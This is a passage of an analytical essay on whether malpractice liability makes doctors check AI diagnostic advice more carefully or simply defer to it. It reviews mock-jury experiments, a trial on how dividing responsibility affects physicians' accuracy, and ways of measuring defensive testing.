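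A hospital's lawyers could fairly conclude from this that doctors should read each case before seeing the AI's analysis, but research on accuracy gives less support for that order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first may have done slightly better. A second reading with the AI's analysis protects a patient only if the doctor is willing to revise the first, and Fogliato's veterinary radiologists hardly changed their minds after reading first.

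### Whether AI's support protects a doctor

Legal scholars once worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in an experiment with 2,000 US adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where physicians serve as the experts who largely decide malpractice cases.

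Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision.

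| Dose the patient received | AI's recommendation | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third figure, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

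The paper's main comparison is between doctors who accepted standard advice and doctors who rejected it, and all three groups rated acceptance as more reasonable. But a doctor who rejected standard advice departed from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. Among the US public, that support raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised ratings by about 0.8 points for a nonstandard dose, and the apparent increase for a standard dose could be due to chance.

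A malpractice insurer has warned that following AI against the standard of care is by definition a violation, but these findings suggest that people may judge it less strictly. The effects are small, however, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and took part out of interest, so they may be friendlier to AI than the experts a court would appoint. The case also concerned a treatment, and a jury might judge a diagnosis differently because the correct diagnosis often becomes known later.

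In both these experiments and Bernstein's, doctors looked more reasonable when the AI supported them, which gives doctors some reason to agree with the AI.

### Telling physicians that they are responsible

None of the mock-jury studies observed what doctors do under that pressure. Liu and Wu (2026) came closer in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* by telling physicians how responsibility would be divided and then measuring their diagnoses.

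They recruited licensed hospital physicians in China through an online platform and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise.

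The groups differed in the statement about responsibility that physicians read at the start and in a prompt they saw before finalising each case. One group was told that responsibility was fully theirs, and another that it was shared equally. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw a reminder of accountability when they and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
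|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – | 0.150 |
| Full | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. The interval allows for a gain or a loss of about one case in ten, so responsibility could still have an effect, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that more of it produces better checking. Physicians who shared responsibility equally may have done worse, and they were clearly more overconfident. The reminder at the moment of disagreement added about one and a quarter correct diagnoses out of ten.

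Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than physicians in the other two groups. Yet about half of one group's final diagnoses were correct, compared with more than 70% of the other's. The difference evidently came from which diagnoses they changed. A rule that only makes doctors more or less willing to defer would not address this.

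Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing let physicians leave some of the effort to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The dynamic arrangement also combined a message about responsibility with a prompt at a useful moment. The trial had no group that received only a prompt such as "you and the AI disagree; check again", which might work just as well. If it does, the finding is about software design and has little to do with liability.

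The trial has other limitations. Nobody could sue these physicians, no patient could be hurt, and the physicians knew which arrangement they were working under. They saw only ten cases, which take about an hour, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that a doctor who sees the same reminder thirty times a day may stop reading it. Liu and Wu specified their analysis in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. Their description of the randomisation may also be incomplete, because assigning 96 people independently at random would put exactly 24 in each of the four groups only about once in 900 attempts.

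### More checking, more deference or more tests

Fear of lawsuits is common enough to affect how doctors work. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which this fear troubled more than 52% of respondents. The article also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer can find a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI years later.

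With such a record, careful checking does little to protect a doctor. A radiologist who studies a flagged area for five minutes and decides it is harmless leaves the same record as one who dismisses the flag at a glance, unless the hospital records more than the final report. Agreeing with the AI or ordering another scan takes little time and is easy to show afterwards. When doctors are short of time, liability is therefore more likely to make them defer to the AI or order more tests than check more carefully, though no study described here has measured this in practice.

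In experiments, doctors follow wrong advice even when they face no legal risk, so the law could worsen this habit without having created it. Deferring to the AI also protects doctors only partly. If the AI misses a bleed and the doctor agrees with it, the doctor may still lose the lawsuit, since some participants sided with the patient in those versions.

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order extra tests to protect themselves. Bernstein told Bettelheim he worries that AI will lead to more follow-up scans and exams, raising costs and making patients more anxious. This is a prediction, since his experiments did not measure what anyone ordered.

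By the earlier rule, a test is worthwhile for the patient if p × M, the chance of disease times the harm of missing it, is greater than T, the harm of the test. Let L be what a missed diagnosis would cost the doctor, in the same units. A doctor who counts both costs orders the test if

p × (M + L) > T

Suppose a missed bleed is 100 times as bad for the patient as another scan, so that scanning is worthwhile above a risk of 1%. If L adds another 50, the doctor scans above 0.67%, and scans for patients whose risk is between 0.67% and 1% are defensive. Suppose the AI has flagged the scan, and L rises in proportion to the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, which rose from 56.3% to 72.9%. L is then about 65, and the threshold falls to 0.61%.

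In this example, the AI's effect on the jury adds little to the defensive testing that fear of lawsuits already causes. A doctor who greatly overestimates the risk of losing a lawsuit would scan far more. Many scans that follow a flag would not be defensive, because a flag from a good aid can mean the patient's risk is well above 1%.

### What real claims could show

Records of malpractice claims could show whether patients sue more often, or win more, after a doctor has overruled a correct AI. Insurers would need to link each claim to what the AI displayed and what the doctor first thought and finally decided. They would also need to count the disagreements that led to no claim, because lawsuits alone can't show how risky it is to disagree with the AI.

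Claims are rare, so this would take a lot of data. If one scan in 10,000 led to a claim, researchers would need nearly 800,000 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 in 10,000. Claims are also a poor measure of unnecessary tests, because few patients sue over a scan that found nothing.

Hospital records would show changes in doctors' behaviour much sooner. If the draft becomes law, researchers could compare hospitals in Utah with similar ones in neighbouring states before and after the change. They would record how long doctors spent on flagged scans, how often they abandoned their own first reading, and how often they ordered another test. If doctors order a follow-up scan in 30% of the cases where they think the AI's flag is wrong, about 960 such cases in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 36%.

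Researchers would then have to follow the patients. If doctors took longer over flagged scans and corrected more of the AI's mistakes, the law would have improved their checking, but if they abandoned correct first readings more often, it would have made them defer to the AI. Extra scans would be good medicine, whatever the doctor's motive, if they found disease about as often as other follow-up scans. If they found almost none, patients would be having them mainly for the doctor's legal protection.
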